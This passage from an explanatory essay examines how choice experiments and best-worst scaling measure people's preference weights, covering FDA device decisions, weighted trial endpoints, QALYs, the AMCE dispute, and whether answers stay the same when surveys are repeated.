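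In January 2015, FDA approved the Maestro, an implant that blocks signals in the vagus nerve to reduce appetite. According to Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, which reproduces FDA's summary of the evidence, the implant had missed its main targets in a trial of 239 people. Patients with a working device lost 24.4% of their excess weight in a year, compared with 15.9% for those with a sham device, which was less than the 10-percentage-point difference the trial required. Excess weight is only part of body weight, so these percentages aren't comparable with the 10% in the survey. Drug Discovery and Development reports that FDA considered the trial, the advice of its expert panel, and the survey's finding that some patients would accept the risks for the expected weight loss. RTI International, which worked on the survey, calls this the first time a preference study affected the approval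 of a new device. FDA had other evidence in favour of approval, so it is hard to tell how much the survey affected the decision.

Acceptable risk varies widely between people. *Guidance or Misdirection?* gives separate coefficients for three groups of respondents to a survey about heart-failure devices. The coefficients imply that the most risk-tolerant group would accept about a 13% risk of death within 30 days in exchange for an additional year in class II heart failure, the second mildest of four classes. The other two groups would accept about 3% and 1.4%. A regulator who used an average might refuse a device that the first group would accept.

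By 2020, FDA had included preference studies in five completed decisions about marketing devices, according to *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process*. In March 2026, FDA replaced its 2016 guidance with *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*. The earlier version dealt mainly with applications to market a device, while the new one covers everything from early clinical studies to enforcement. Companies don't have to submit preference studies, and the guidance doesn't bind FDA. In a talk about the new guidance, FDA economist David Gebben suggests using best-worst scaling to find out which outcomes a clinical trial should measure.

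### Weights for clinical trial endpoints

Many heart trials combine several bad outcomes, such as death, stroke and hospital admission, into one endpoint and count whichever happens first. Reed and Gouda (2025), in *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints*, point out that a patient who is hospitalized after three months then counts as worse off than one who dies after four. Weighting the outcomes by their importance could correct this. In one object-case survey they describe, 1,028 patients with an irregular heartbeat compared nine outcomes. The ranking of the outcomes was consistent across ages, sexes and racial groups, but the size of the weights varied by sex and race.

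Reed and Gouda warn that investigators could influence weights from a DCE by choosing wider or narrower ranges. Suppose a survey varies the risk of stroke from 0% to 10% and the risk of death from 0% to 2%, and going from the lowest to the highest level of either risk lowers utility by 1. The two risks have equal importance shares, but each percentage point of death risk lowers utility by 0.50 and each percentage point of stroke risk lowers it by 0.10. Reed and Gouda recommend comparing the effects of a one-percentage-point change in each risk, which here makes one death count as much as five strokes.

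Udogwu, Howe and colleagues (2019), in *A patient-centered composite endpoint weighting technique for orthopaedic trauma research*, show how much weights can change a result. They asked 396 patients who had had surgery for a fracture to pick the best and worst of three outcomes at a time. From the estimated utilities they calculated weights of 0.93 for a deep infection, 0.88 for a problem with bone healing and 0.20 for a superficial infection. Then they invented a trial of two treatments:

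| Outcome | Weight | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep infection | 0.93 | 61 | 91 |
| Bone healing problem | 0.88 | 30 | 55 |
| Superficial infection | 0.20 | 98 | 42 |

The usual analysis of first events found no difference, with a hazard ratio of 1.02 (a ratio below 1 favours treatment A). A weighted analysis that also counted repeated events gave 0.72. The weights seem to explain most of the change, since the weighted events total about 103 for A and 141 for B, a ratio of 0.73. However, a third analysis, which used the weights to rank patients, found no significant difference.

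The formula for the weights is open to objection because it gives all severe outcomes weights close to 1. Each weight is 1 minus the logit's predicted chance that patients would pick the outcome as the best of those in the endpoint. If death joined the three outcomes above, its weight would be 0.997, and preventing 14 deep infections would make up for causing 13 deaths. The patients' answers don't support that, since the gap in utility between death and a deep infection was 3.22, larger than the 2.40 between a deep and a superficial infection. Reed and Gouda note that very few trials use a weighted endpoint as their main outcome.

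### From a measured weight to a value weight

A measured weight describes how people choose, but someone has to adopt a value weight, which sets how much a consideration should count in a decision. In the study by Udogwu and colleagues, patients supplied the utilities, but the researchers chose the formula that made a deep infection count almost as much as a death.

The decision-maker also has to choose whose answers to use. In a survey about coronary procedures that Reed and Gouda cite, doctors ranked death during the procedure first, long-term survival second and kidney failure requiring dialysis sixth. Patients ranked kidney failure requiring dialysis first and long-term survival tenth. More precise estimates wouldn't settle which ranking a trial should use. Regulators keep this decision for themselves. In *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies*, European regulators said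 they rarely received such studies and could consider them case by case when weighing benefits against risks.

The developer of an AI assistant would face the same choice before building a measured exchange rate into the system's objective. The survey shows that users would accept four more wrongful refusals per 100 to avoid one percentage point of errors. But users were thinking of their own convenience, and some errors harm other people, such as a patient whose doctor relies on a wrong answer. The developer might decide that a percentage point of errors should count as much as ten wrongful refusals per 100. The survey can't show that ten is right, so the developer would have to defend that figure with evidence about the harm and an argument about how much the harm should count.

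## Comparing and combining weights across people

A change to an AI assistant usually helps some users and annoys others. Suppose a developer stops keeping conversations and raises its price to cover the cost. One user cares about privacy and another about money, so the developer wants to know whether the first gains more than the second loses. Choice surveys can show how much weight each user gives to privacy relative to money. It is much less clear whether these surveys can show that something matters more to one person than to another.

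### Do larger coefficients mean that someone cares more?

Suppose one user has the coefficients from the running example and a second user's coefficients are all half as large. The first chooses assistant A over B 71% of the time and the second 61%, but their exchange rates are identical.

The second user may care half as much about everything, or may care just as much but answer less carefully. The logit predicts the same probabilities in both cases for every possible task, so asking more questions can't distinguish them. Repeating a question doesn't help either, because someone who answers carelessly and someone who finds two assistants almost equally good will both sometimes change their answer.

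This makes it risky to compare coefficients between groups. *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* (Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu, 2026) reanalysed a survey in which 1,605 Americans chose between imaginary candidates for a state legislature, some of whom had done something undemocratic, such as prosecuting journalists. Acharya and colleagues averaged the size of each respondent's coefficients for seven such actions. The average was 0.78 for liberals, 0.53 for moderates and 0.60 for extreme conservatives, and they concluded that concern for democracy is weakest in the "disengaged middle". But disengaged people may also answer less carefully, which would shrink all their coefficients.

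The groups rank in a different order when compared by exchange rates. Moderates would give up 93% of the benefit of voting for their own party to avoid a candidate who had prosecuted journalists, while conservatives would give up 70%. Differences in consistency can't explain this gap, because scale cancels out of a ratio. Still, the ratio doesn't show that moderates care more about journalists, since conservatives may care more about their party. Acharya and colleagues note that apparent differences in taste may partly be differences in scale.

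Researchers can check whether one group's coefficients are all roughly the same multiple of another's. If so, a difference in consistency could explain the whole gap between them. If not, the groups weigh the attributes differently. Mühlbacher and colleagues also mention the generalized multinomial logit, which estimates scale separately from tastes. But it can separate them only by assuming how each varies across people, and someone who cares half as much about everything would still look inconsistent. Mühlbacher and colleagues conclude that nothing can be inferred from comparing different individuals' numbers, because many sets of numbers describe the same choices equally well.

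### Importance shares and anchored scaling

The shares from an object-case survey add up to 100% for everyone, but they still depend on how consistently each person chooses. Utilities of 1, 0 and −1 for accuracy, privacy and a low price give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a less consistent person's utilities are half as large, the shares become 51%, 31% and 19%, so accuracy seems to matter less to that person even if their priorities are the same. Mühlbacher and colleagues argue that expressing all weights as numbers from 0 to 1 removes the effects of scale and, in principle, allows valid comparisons, but this seems too optimistic.

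Weights with a fixed total also can't show whether someone finds every item vital or none of them. Similarly, in Acharya and colleagues' analysis of a survey about tax plans, the tax rate on incomes above $375,000 accounted for about 35% of the variation in utility among Democrats and 12% among Republicans. Republicans may care less about that rate than Democrats do, or they may care just as much about it but more about the rates on lower incomes.

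Anchored scaling adds a question that compares the items with a fixed threshold. After each best-worst task, the researcher might ask which of those items would be worth an extra $5 a month. The model treats the threshold as one more item and sets its utility to zero, so items that people consider worth the money get positive utilities and the rest get negative ones.

Suppose two people have the same unanchored utilities, but one thinks all three items are worth $5 and the other thinks only accuracy is. The last two columns show the model's estimate of how often each person would say an item is worth $5.

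| Item | Share for both people | Anchored utility, person 1 | Anchored utility, person 2 | Worth $5, person 1 | Worth $5, person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 3 | 0.5 | 95% | 62% |
| Privacy | 24% | 2 | −0.5 | 88% | 38% |
| Low price | 9% | 1 | −1.5 | 73% | 18% |

The anchored results show a difference that the shares don't. They show that person 1 cares more, but only if $5 means the same to both people. If the threshold is "important to me" instead, people can interpret it as they like, which is also a weakness of rating scales. Even with anchoring, scale affects how far the items lie from the threshold.

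### Comparing people in money

Willingness to pay has a unit that everyone understands, and scale cancels out of it. In the running example, private conversations are worth $20 a month. If a second person differs only in having a price coefficient of −0.02 instead of −0.04, all their money values are twice as large, so private conversations are worth $40 a month to them.

The second person may be richer, so that a dollar matters less to them. Or they may need money just as much but care twice as much about everything the assistant does. Both explanations fit the same exchange rates, so the survey can't distinguish them. A developer who adds up dollar amounts across people treats an extra dollar as equally valuable to everyone, and will tend to favour what rich users want.

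The usual remedy is to give a dollar less weight when it belongs to someone with a higher income. If the second person earns twice as much and the developer assumes the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, the $40 counts as $20 and the two people are equal again. The developer has to justify this rule with evidence from outside the survey about how much a dollar matters to people with different incomes, or with a view about fairness.

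### Setting full health at 1 and death at 0

Health economists face the same problem when they compare treatments for different patients. Many use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes a person's health in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A value set turns each combination of answers into a number, with full health at 1 and death at 0. Multiplying this number by the years spent in that state of health gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

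A DCE can produce such numbers if length of life is one of its attributes. Suppose each year in full health adds 0.50 to utility, and severe pain takes away 0.20 for every year it lasts. A year in severe pain then adds 0.30, which is 60% of what a year in full health adds, so its value is 0.60. Ten years in severe pain count as six QALYs. If the 0.50 and the 0.20 were both half as large, the value would still be 0.60, so the anchors remove differences in scale. A condition that took away more than 0.50 a year would have a negative value, meaning people consider it worse than death.

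The anchors make people comparable on the assumption that a year in full health is worth the same to everyone. That year scores 1 both for someone who loves life and for someone who finds little in it. No choice experiment can test this assumption, because a person's answers only show how that person weighs pain against length of life. The justification is ethical, since many people would consider it unfair for a health service to give priority to patients who enjoy life more.

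The convention can also seem unfair. Saving someone who will live ten years in full health produces ten QALYs, but saving someone who will live ten years in severe pain produces only six. A service that maximises QALYs would therefore save the first person if it could save only one. Value sets normally average the general public's answers, and people who live with severe pain might not agree that it reduces the value of a year by 40%.

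### Whose health gains should count more?

Economic evaluations usually give a QALY the same value whoever receives it. In *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol for a mixed methods Person Trade Off...*, Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues (2024) note that this assumption isn't necessary. They plan to ask Australians whether health gains for people aged up to 24 should count for more than gains for adults of 40 or 55. The resulting numbers, called equity weights, measure how respondents think society should treat equal benefits to a child and an adult, not how much each of them benefits.

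In a DCE on this subject, the profiles are programmes that differ in attributes such as the patients' age, the severity of their illness and the size of the health gain. If treating children instead of adults adds 0.50 to a programme's utility and each additional year of life per patient adds 0.25, respondents would give up two years of life per patient to treat children. The method can also compare age with other grounds for priority. The experiment by Whitty and colleagues, for example, varied the patients' average age from 10 to 85 and whether the treatment met a particular need of Indigenous Queenslanders or of people in rural areas.

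Peasgood and colleagues chose a simpler method, the person trade-off. Respondents choose between treating a group of children and a group of adults who would all gain equally, and the researcher varies the group sizes until the respondent finds the groups equally deserving. If 50 children are equivalent to 100 adults, a child's gain has a weight of 2. They chose this method partly because a DCE wouldn't give them an age weight for each person to compare with that person's other answers, and partly because respondents may read other things into age. In their pilot, some thought the patients' life expectancy was an effect of the treatment, despite being told otherwise.

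When questions vary only age, people may give it more weight than they would if they saw other considerations alongside it. Peasgood and colleagues therefore suggest that such questions may give the maximum strength of the preference. Some respondents also choose the same group however small it gets, and the average weight can depend more on how researchers handle these answers and calculate the average than on what most respondents said. Suppose nine people say that 80 children are equivalent to 100 adults, and a tenth always chooses the children, which the researcher records as 1 child for 100 adults. Dividing 100 by the average number of children, 72.1, gives a weight of 1.39. Leaving the tenth person out gives 1.25, while averaging the ten individual weights gives 11.1.

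People may also reject the policy that their answers imply. Peasgood and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Rowen and colleagues in which a DCE found more support for giving priority to patients near the end of life than direct questions about attitudes did. Peasgood and colleagues plan to test whether forcing people to choose creates a preference that would disappear if they could answer "equivalent". Choosing between patients also makes some respondents uncomfortable. One participant in Whitty and colleagues' study wondered whether it was right to favour younger people, or those without an alternative treatment, and thought that a points system might help. The researchers ran the experiment partly because such surveys could supply the points for that kind of system, so at least this participant did not start with a ready-made set of weights.

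### How an average can differ from what most people want

Researchers usually average weights across people, and the result can depend on what they average. For the two people who value private conversations at $20 and $40 a month, the average value is $30, but dividing the average privacy coefficient by the average price coefficient gives about $27. Averaging coefficients also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because their coefficients are larger.

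The AMCE doesn't use coefficients, but it has caused the most dispute. Suppose five people choose between AI assistants that are either accurate or inaccurate and that either keep conversations or don't. Three put accuracy first and mildly prefer an assistant that keeps conversations, because it can remember what they told it. The other two put privacy first and want an assistant that doesn't keep them. All five prefer accuracy, other things being equal, and nobody makes mistakes in choosing.

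For each of the first three, keeping conversations matters only when the two assistants are equally accurate, which happens in half of random pairs. In those pairs, it raises the chance that they choose the assistant by 0.50 on average, so the overall effect is +0.25. For the other two, conversations always come first, and keeping them lowers the chance by 0.50. The AMCE is:

(3 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.50) / 5 = −0.05

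Keeping conversations makes people less likely to choose an assistant on average, although three of the five prefer it.

The Borda count produces the same result. It is a voting rule in which each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

| Assistant | Points from each of the three | Points from each of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, keeps conversations | 3 | 1 |
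| Accurate, doesn't keep them | 2 | 3 |
| Inaccurate, keeps conversations | 1 | 0 |
| Inaccurate, doesn't keep them | 0 | 2 |

For each of the three, assistants that keep conversations get an average of 2 points and the others get 1. For each of the two, the averages are 0.5 and 2.5. Dividing the differences of +1 and −2 by the number of assistants, which is four, gives +0.25 and −0.50 again.

### The dispute over the AMCE

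Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik made this criticism in a 2022 paper. As Acharya and colleagues summarise it, they showed that the AMCE can indicate the opposite of what a majority prefers. Readers of a report that says voters "prefer" one kind of candidate will probably think it means most voters, but the AMCE doesn't support that conclusion.

Bansak and co-authors replied that the AMCE answers a different but useful question. According to Acharya and colleagues, Bansak and co-authors showed that it corresponds to the effect of an attribute on a candidate's share of the vote, and argued that researchers should choose the measure that suits their question. The reply holds in the example, where assistants that keep conversations would get an average of 47.5% of the five people's choices against randomly drawn rivals, and the others would get 52.5%. The difference is the AMCE of −5 percentage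 points. A company that wants more customers cares about that difference, whatever most people would say about keeping conversations if the assistants were otherwise identical.

However, an option can win most elections with less than half of the ballots. Suppose the five people vote on which of two assistants their office should install, and only one of the two keeps conversations. That assistant wins 3–2 if it is at least as accurate as the other, and loses 5–0 if it is less accurate. If all four combinations of accuracy are equally likely, it wins three elections in four with only 45% of the ballots. The AMCE would therefore be a poor guide to which kind of assistant the office would install.

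Both sides are right about the mathematics, so they disagree mainly about what researchers want to know. Bansak and co-authors answer the criticism well for studies of sales or vote shares. The criticism still applies when someone uses an AMCE to claim that the public supports a policy, because readers normally take this as a claim about how many people support it.

The AMCE's defenders can also argue that strong preferences should count for more than weak ones. Maskin (2022) makes a similar case for the Borda count. Kenneth Arrow required a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Maskin objects that this makes a voting rule insensitive to how strongly people feel. He relaxes the requirement and shows that the Borda count is then the only rule that satisfies the relaxed version, Arrow's other conditions, a standard set of conditions for majority rule,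 and a mild consistency condition.

In a choice experiment, though, "strongly" only means strongly compared with the other attributes in the survey. If the researcher left out accuracy, all five people would decide based only on whether the assistant keeps conversations, and the AMCE would be +0.10. If the researcher instead kept accuracy and added a two-level attribute, such as speed, that the first three people also put ahead of conversations, the AMCE would be −0.125. The AMCE changes even though nobody's opinion about keeping conversations does. The answers also don't show that the two people who put privacy first care more about it in absolute terms than the other three care about the assistant's memory. Those two may hardly care about AI assistants at all. Everyone makes the same number of choices, which is a reasonable way to treat people equally, but the AMCE doesn't measure how much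 they stand to gain or lose.

### Estimating how many people prefer something

Reporting the share of people who prefer each level would answer the criticism most directly, but a handful of tasks per person is too few to classify respondents reliably. Acharya and colleagues try to get around this with a neural network that predicts each respondent's logit coefficients from characteristics such as party, age and education. They applied it to a survey of 1,191 people who each answered three tasks about political candidates. The average effect of a candidate's gender was close to zero, but the predicted coefficients favoured women for 83% of respondents. These results are compatible because most people's preference for women seemed too weak to decide many of their choices. Gender accounted for only about 3% of the variation in utility, compared with 66% for the candidate's policy agenda.

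The 83% is less certain than it sounds, because the network gives the same coefficients to everyone with the same characteristics. Suppose that in every such group, 60% of people prefer women and 40% prefer men equally strongly. The average in every group would favour women, so the method would report that 100% of people prefer women. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates describe the average person with a given set of characteristics and understate how much people differ. They also note that there is still no formal method for putting margins of error on these shares.

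Acharya and colleagues' results for empathy also raise doubts. The average effect was again close to zero, but the predicted coefficients split almost evenly, with 49% of people favouring empathetic candidates and 51% opposing them. They describe this as a sharp partisan divide, with an average coefficient of −0.28 among Republicans, but elsewhere give averages of −0.01 for Republican women and −0.08 for Republican men, which are inconsistent with −0.28. Empathetic candidates were favoured by 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, so people also disagreed considerably within each party.

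### Reporting groups separately

A latent class model could show the disagreement in the example with five people. Given enough similar respondents, it would divide the sample into a class of 60% who put accuracy first and mildly prefer an assistant that keeps conversations, and a class of 40% who put privacy first. A reader would then know that the AMCE of −0.05 came from a larger group with a weak preference and a smaller group with a strong opposing one, rather than from general indifference.

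Published AMCEs near zero may hide such disagreements. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* criticises Hainmueller and colleagues' conclusion that a presidential candidate's income "does not matter much", because a narrow interval around zero only shows that the average effect is weak. In a survey about immigrants, the overall AMCEs also suggested little difference between countries of origin. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* divided the respondents into either two or three clusters, and in both cases one cluster showed a significant negative effect for immigrants from Iraq. The original study had already found a negative effect for Iraq, so the clusters mainly showed which respondents it came from.

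Classes may also differ only in how carefully people answered, so it is safer to compare their exchange rates than their coefficients.

If the researcher already knows which groups to compare, such as richer and poorer users, analysing each group separately is simpler. But comparing AMCEs between groups can mislead because AMCEs depend on the reference level. The table gives invented figures for how often each group chooses assistants at each price.

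| Monthly price | Richer users | Poorer users |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 54% | 66% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% |
| $20 | 46% | 34% |

Richer and poorer users both choose $10 assistants half the time, but they differ on the free and $20 ones. With $0 as the reference, the AMCE of a $10 price is −4 percentage points for richer users and −16 for poorer ones, which can be misread as a disagreement about $10 assistants. The percentages in the table are marginal means, which don't need a reference level. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which 14,239 people each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, reports marginal means in the main text and AMCEs in a supplement. Marginal means still depend on how consistently people answer, because careless answers pull them all towards 50%.

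Splitting the sample also makes the estimates less precise, and a researcher who tests 20 differences between groups at the 5% level can expect one to look significant by chance. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) compares several ways to deal with this, including corrections for multiple tests and Bayesian models. Choosing a few groups before running the survey helps.

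Sometimes the developer can avoid averaging. If each user can decide whether the assistant keeps their conversations, all five people in the example can have what they prefer. The survey then only has to show that enough people on each side care to make the setting worth building.

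## Do people give the same answers twice?

Respondents usually answer a choice survey once, in a few minutes, but a developer may rely on the resulting weights for years. Researchers test how stable the answers are by asking the same people the same questions again. They can check whether each person repeats their choices, whether each person's weights stay the same, or whether the weights of the whole sample do. People with fixed weights will still change some of their choices, and changes by different people can cancel out, so the sample's weights may stay about the same even when many individual choices change.

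### How often should two answers match?

With the coefficients from the running example, a person has a 71% chance of choosing assistant A over B. If the person answers twice and the errors are independent, they choose A both times with probability 0.71² = 0.504 and B both times with probability 0.29² = 0.084. The two answers match only about 59% of the time, even though the person's weights haven't changed.

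| Chance of choosing the preferred option | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 71% | 59% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

People's two answers will agree more often if the errors reflect lasting influences, such as a bad experience with a similar product, because these affect both answers. Agreement also depends on how hard the tasks are. A D-efficient design favours close choices, so people will change more answers than in a survey full of obvious choices, even if their weights are equally stable in both.

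Suppose 400 people with these coefficients answer the question twice. About 165 of them will change their answer, but roughly as many will switch from A to B as from B to A, so A's share of the choices will typically move by only about three percentage points.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

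If 80% of answers match and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Kappa helps in comparing a two-option survey with a five-option one, but it doesn't measure whether weights are stable. If everyone has a 71% chance of choosing A each time, the expected agreement and the chance agreement are both 59%, so kappa is zero even though nobody's weights have changed.

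### Repeated choice experiments

Most of the repeat studies in health cover surveys that value states of health. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, Gamper, Holzner and colleagues (2018) gave German and French participants 16 tasks about quality of life with cancer. In *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques*, Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues (2018) interviewed Indonesians about a version of the EQ-5D with five levels for each area of health. In *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*, Xie, Wu and Chen (2022) interviewed people in China about another health questionnaire, the SF-6Dv2. The table also includes a Swiss survey about wastewater and a Kenyan one about treatment for depression.

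| Survey | People who answered twice | Interval | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life with cancer, Germany | 300 | 4–6 weeks | 80.2% | 0.605 |
| Quality of life with cancer, France | 305 | 4–6 weeks | 70.6% | 0.411 |
| EQ-5D-5L, Indonesia | 226 | 2 weeks | 72.5% | not given |
| SF-6Dv2, China | 162 | 2 weeks | 76.4% | 0.528 |
| Wastewater treatment, Switzerland | 304 | 6 months | 63% | not given |
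| Wastewater treatment, Switzerland | 245 | 2 years | 59% | not given |
| Depression treatment, Kenya | 153 | same survey | 57.9% | not given |

The first four rows are about what we would expect from people who have stable weights but sometimes answer inconsistently. If all tasks were equally hard, people who chose their preferred option 82% of the time would give matching answers 71% of the time, and people who chose it 89% of the time would give matching answers 80% of the time.

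In most of these studies, the values for the whole sample were steadier than the individual answers. Gamper and colleagues compared the values of health states between the two rounds using the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when both rounds give identical values, and found it was above 0.79 in both countries. The average value still differed by 0.08 in Germany and 0.05 in France, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. A treatment that improves health by 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from a change of this size. The Germans repeated more of their choices but their values differed more, so the values for a sample can change between rounds even when individuals answer fairly consistently.

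In an Indonesian DCE, the relative importance of the areas of health shifted within two weeks. Values from a time trade-off stayed much the same. In that method, people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in poorer health. Purba and colleagues therefore call for a critical look at the reliability of DCE results. But each round of the DCE had only 1,582 answers, seven from each of 226 people, to estimate 20 coefficients for five areas with five levels each, so random variation could account for some of the shift. The evidence that the time trade-off was stable is also weak. Values for 82 of 86 health states did not change significantly, but with ten answers per person, each state had only about 26 valuations. In China, the ranking of the areas of health was fairly stable with both methods.

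Money values can change even when the coefficients seem stable, as they did in the Swiss survey. People chose between the current situation and two policies for removing chemical residues from wastewater, and the researchers repeated the survey after six months and after two years. The coefficients did not differ significantly over the two years. Yet among the 131 people who answered all three times, the amount people would pay for a nationwide reduction in risk fell by 25% in the first six months and was still 15% below its original value after two years.

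Small changes in two coefficients can have this effect. If the privacy coefficient in the assistant survey moved from −0.80 to −0.72 and the price coefficient from −0.04 to −0.045, the value of private conversations would drop from $20 to $16 a month. When the Swiss researchers asked people directly how much they would pay, the average fell by 18% over two years. They called these answers stable because the fall wasn't statistically significant. But it was slightly larger than the fall in the DCE, so the methods seem to differ in precision rather than stability.

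The Swiss researchers also repeated a task within the first survey, and about 80% of people gave the same answer both times. The drop to 63% six months later suggests that momentary inconsistency doesn't explain all of the changed answers. However, people may have given matching answers within the first survey because they remembered what they had chosen a few minutes before.

The Kenyan result is the hardest to reconcile with stable weights. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, Kumar, Tele and colleagues (2023) repeated one of ten tasks, in which respondents chose between two treatments or neither. Only 57.9% gave the same answer both times, not far above the 50% expected if everyone had picked one of the two treatments at random. The share choosing each option barely changed (p = 0.415), so stable overall shares are weak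 evidence that individuals answer consistently. The low agreement also casts doubt on the statistical model. Some of its average coefficients were as large as 38, but in a logit model a utility difference of 5 makes one option more than 99% likely to be chosen. If those estimates were right, nearly everyone should have given the same answer twice.

### Repeated best-worst surveys

*Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-Y-3L Best-Worst Scaling Choices...* (Xiong, Dalziel and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the profile case in Spain. Participants saw 13 or 14 descriptions of a person's health in five areas and picked the best and worst feature of each. About three days later, 323 adolescents aged 11 to 17 and 470 adults did the same tasks again. Both groups repeated 57% of their "best" answers. Adolescents repeated 51% of their "worst" answers and adults 53%.

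These percentages are lower than in the health DCEs partly because respondents chose among five features, so chance alone would produce about 20% agreement instead of 50%. Kappa was 0.46 for "best" in both groups. For "worst", it was 0.39 for adolescents and 0.41 for adults. These values are close to the kappa in the French DCE and below those in the German and Chinese ones. The lower values for "worst" fit Huls and colleagues' finding that "worst" choices were the least consistent.

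The weights for each group changed much less. The table shows the importance of severe problems in each area relative to being very worried, sad or unhappy, which is set at 1.

| Area | Adolescents, first round | Adolescents, second round | Adults, first round | Adults, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 1.49 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Looking after myself | 1.26 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
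| Usual activities | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| Pain or discomfort | 1.72 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.40 |

None of the differences was significant. For adults, this is good evidence of stability, because the confidence intervals rule out changes much larger than 0.15. For adolescents, the interval for pain includes a fall of up to 0.41, about a quarter of the original weight.

Some evidence on the object case comes from work on labelling text for computers. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people judge how positive or negative pieces of text were. With the same total number of answers, best-worst scaling gave significantly more reliable scores than a rating scale, and the advantage was clearest with about five answers or fewer per item. This supports using best-worst questions when answers are scarce, but people are likely to agree far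 more about how positive a phrase sounds than about how much privacy matters.

Vo, Woode and Chen (2026) study something closer to value weights in *Test-Retest Reliability of Case 1 Best-Worst Scaling*. They asked members of the Australian public to compare 20 considerations about the use of AI in health care, and repeated the survey six months later. In both rounds, the most important considerations were that AI doesn't cause harm, is accurate, and protects privacy and data security. The least important were involving patients and the public in development, letting industry regulate itself, knowing who funded the system, and promoting innovation. The importance of social considerations varied much more than that of legal and ethical ones.

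Men and women both put safety and privacy first but had different concerns about governance and transparency. People with high incomes placed more emphasis on individual autonomy and formal regulation, while people with low incomes placed more on accountability and protection. Vo and colleagues describe the reliability as good for the full sample and for the subgroups, but they don't report the correlations in their conference abstract.

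The analysis included only the 316 people who said their attitude to AI hadn't changed, which favours a finding of stability. This is a good way to test whether best-worst scaling measures priorities consistently, and the results support the method. But they don't show that the public's priorities for AI stayed the same for six months. A developer deciding how often to repeat a survey needs to know about the people whose attitudes did change.

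### When circumstances change

Luyten and Kessels (2023), in *Stability of Stated Preferences*, tested how a major event affects weights. In December 2019, they asked people in Flanders to choose between vaccination programmes competing for public money. They repeated the survey in April 2020, during Belgium's first COVID-19 lockdown, and 612 people with acceptable answers took part both times.

Most attributes kept roughly the same importance. But the number of deaths a vaccine would prevent counted for less than before, while the chance to eradicate the disease remained one of the two most important attributes. Luyten and Kessels describe the changes as relatively small for such an extreme event, but they look larger when the value of eradication is expressed in deaths prevented. Among the people who answered twice, the average coefficients imply that eradicating a disease was worth as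 much as preventing about 79 deaths in December and about 131 in April. Someone who used the December figure to choose between vaccines in April would have considerably undervalued eradication by respondents' standards at the time.

The survey can't show which figure is the better guide to policy. People may have learned something about infectious disease by living through an epidemic, or they may have been reacting to the news. There was no third round, so it is also unclear whether the change lasted.

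### Repeating moral choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six cases in every session, changing the order of the patients and their features so that people were less likely to recognise the cases. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

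In one controversial case, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. Overall, people chose A 53% of the time, but individuals were much more consistent, with 86% of answers going to the patient that the person chose more often.

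Boerstler and colleagues report that people departed from their usual choice about 10–18% of the time on controversial cases, although the averages for individual cases ranged only from 10% to 14%. On cases where nearly everyone agreed, people did so 1% of the time or less. But only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six cases.

These percentages measure how often people departed from their usual answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the agreement rates in the health DCEs, which compare two answers. Judging by the average and spread of the scores, two answers by the same person to the case above would match about 80% of the time. That is as high as the rate in the German DCE, even though the researchers chose the case to be controversial. Seeing the case up to 20 times may have helped people settle on an answer.

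People don't seem to change their answers out of carelessness. In the same case, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims, as the random utility model predicts.

### Do a person's moral weights change?

To find out whether people's weights had changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

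| Models compared | Average agreement, first study | Average agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |
| Simulated person who always follows one rule | 88% | 89% |

The last row shows that more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions would appear even if the person never changed, because sixty answers are too few to estimate the model exactly. Boerstler and colleagues interpret the remaining gap, between about 80% and 88%, as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulated person never makes an error, and someone with fixed weights who made ordinary random errors would also score below 88%. Simulating that kind of person would be a fairer test.

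They were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others. The comparison understates this gap because the models compared between people were based on all of each person's sessions, while the models compared within a person were based on one session each and were therefore noisier.

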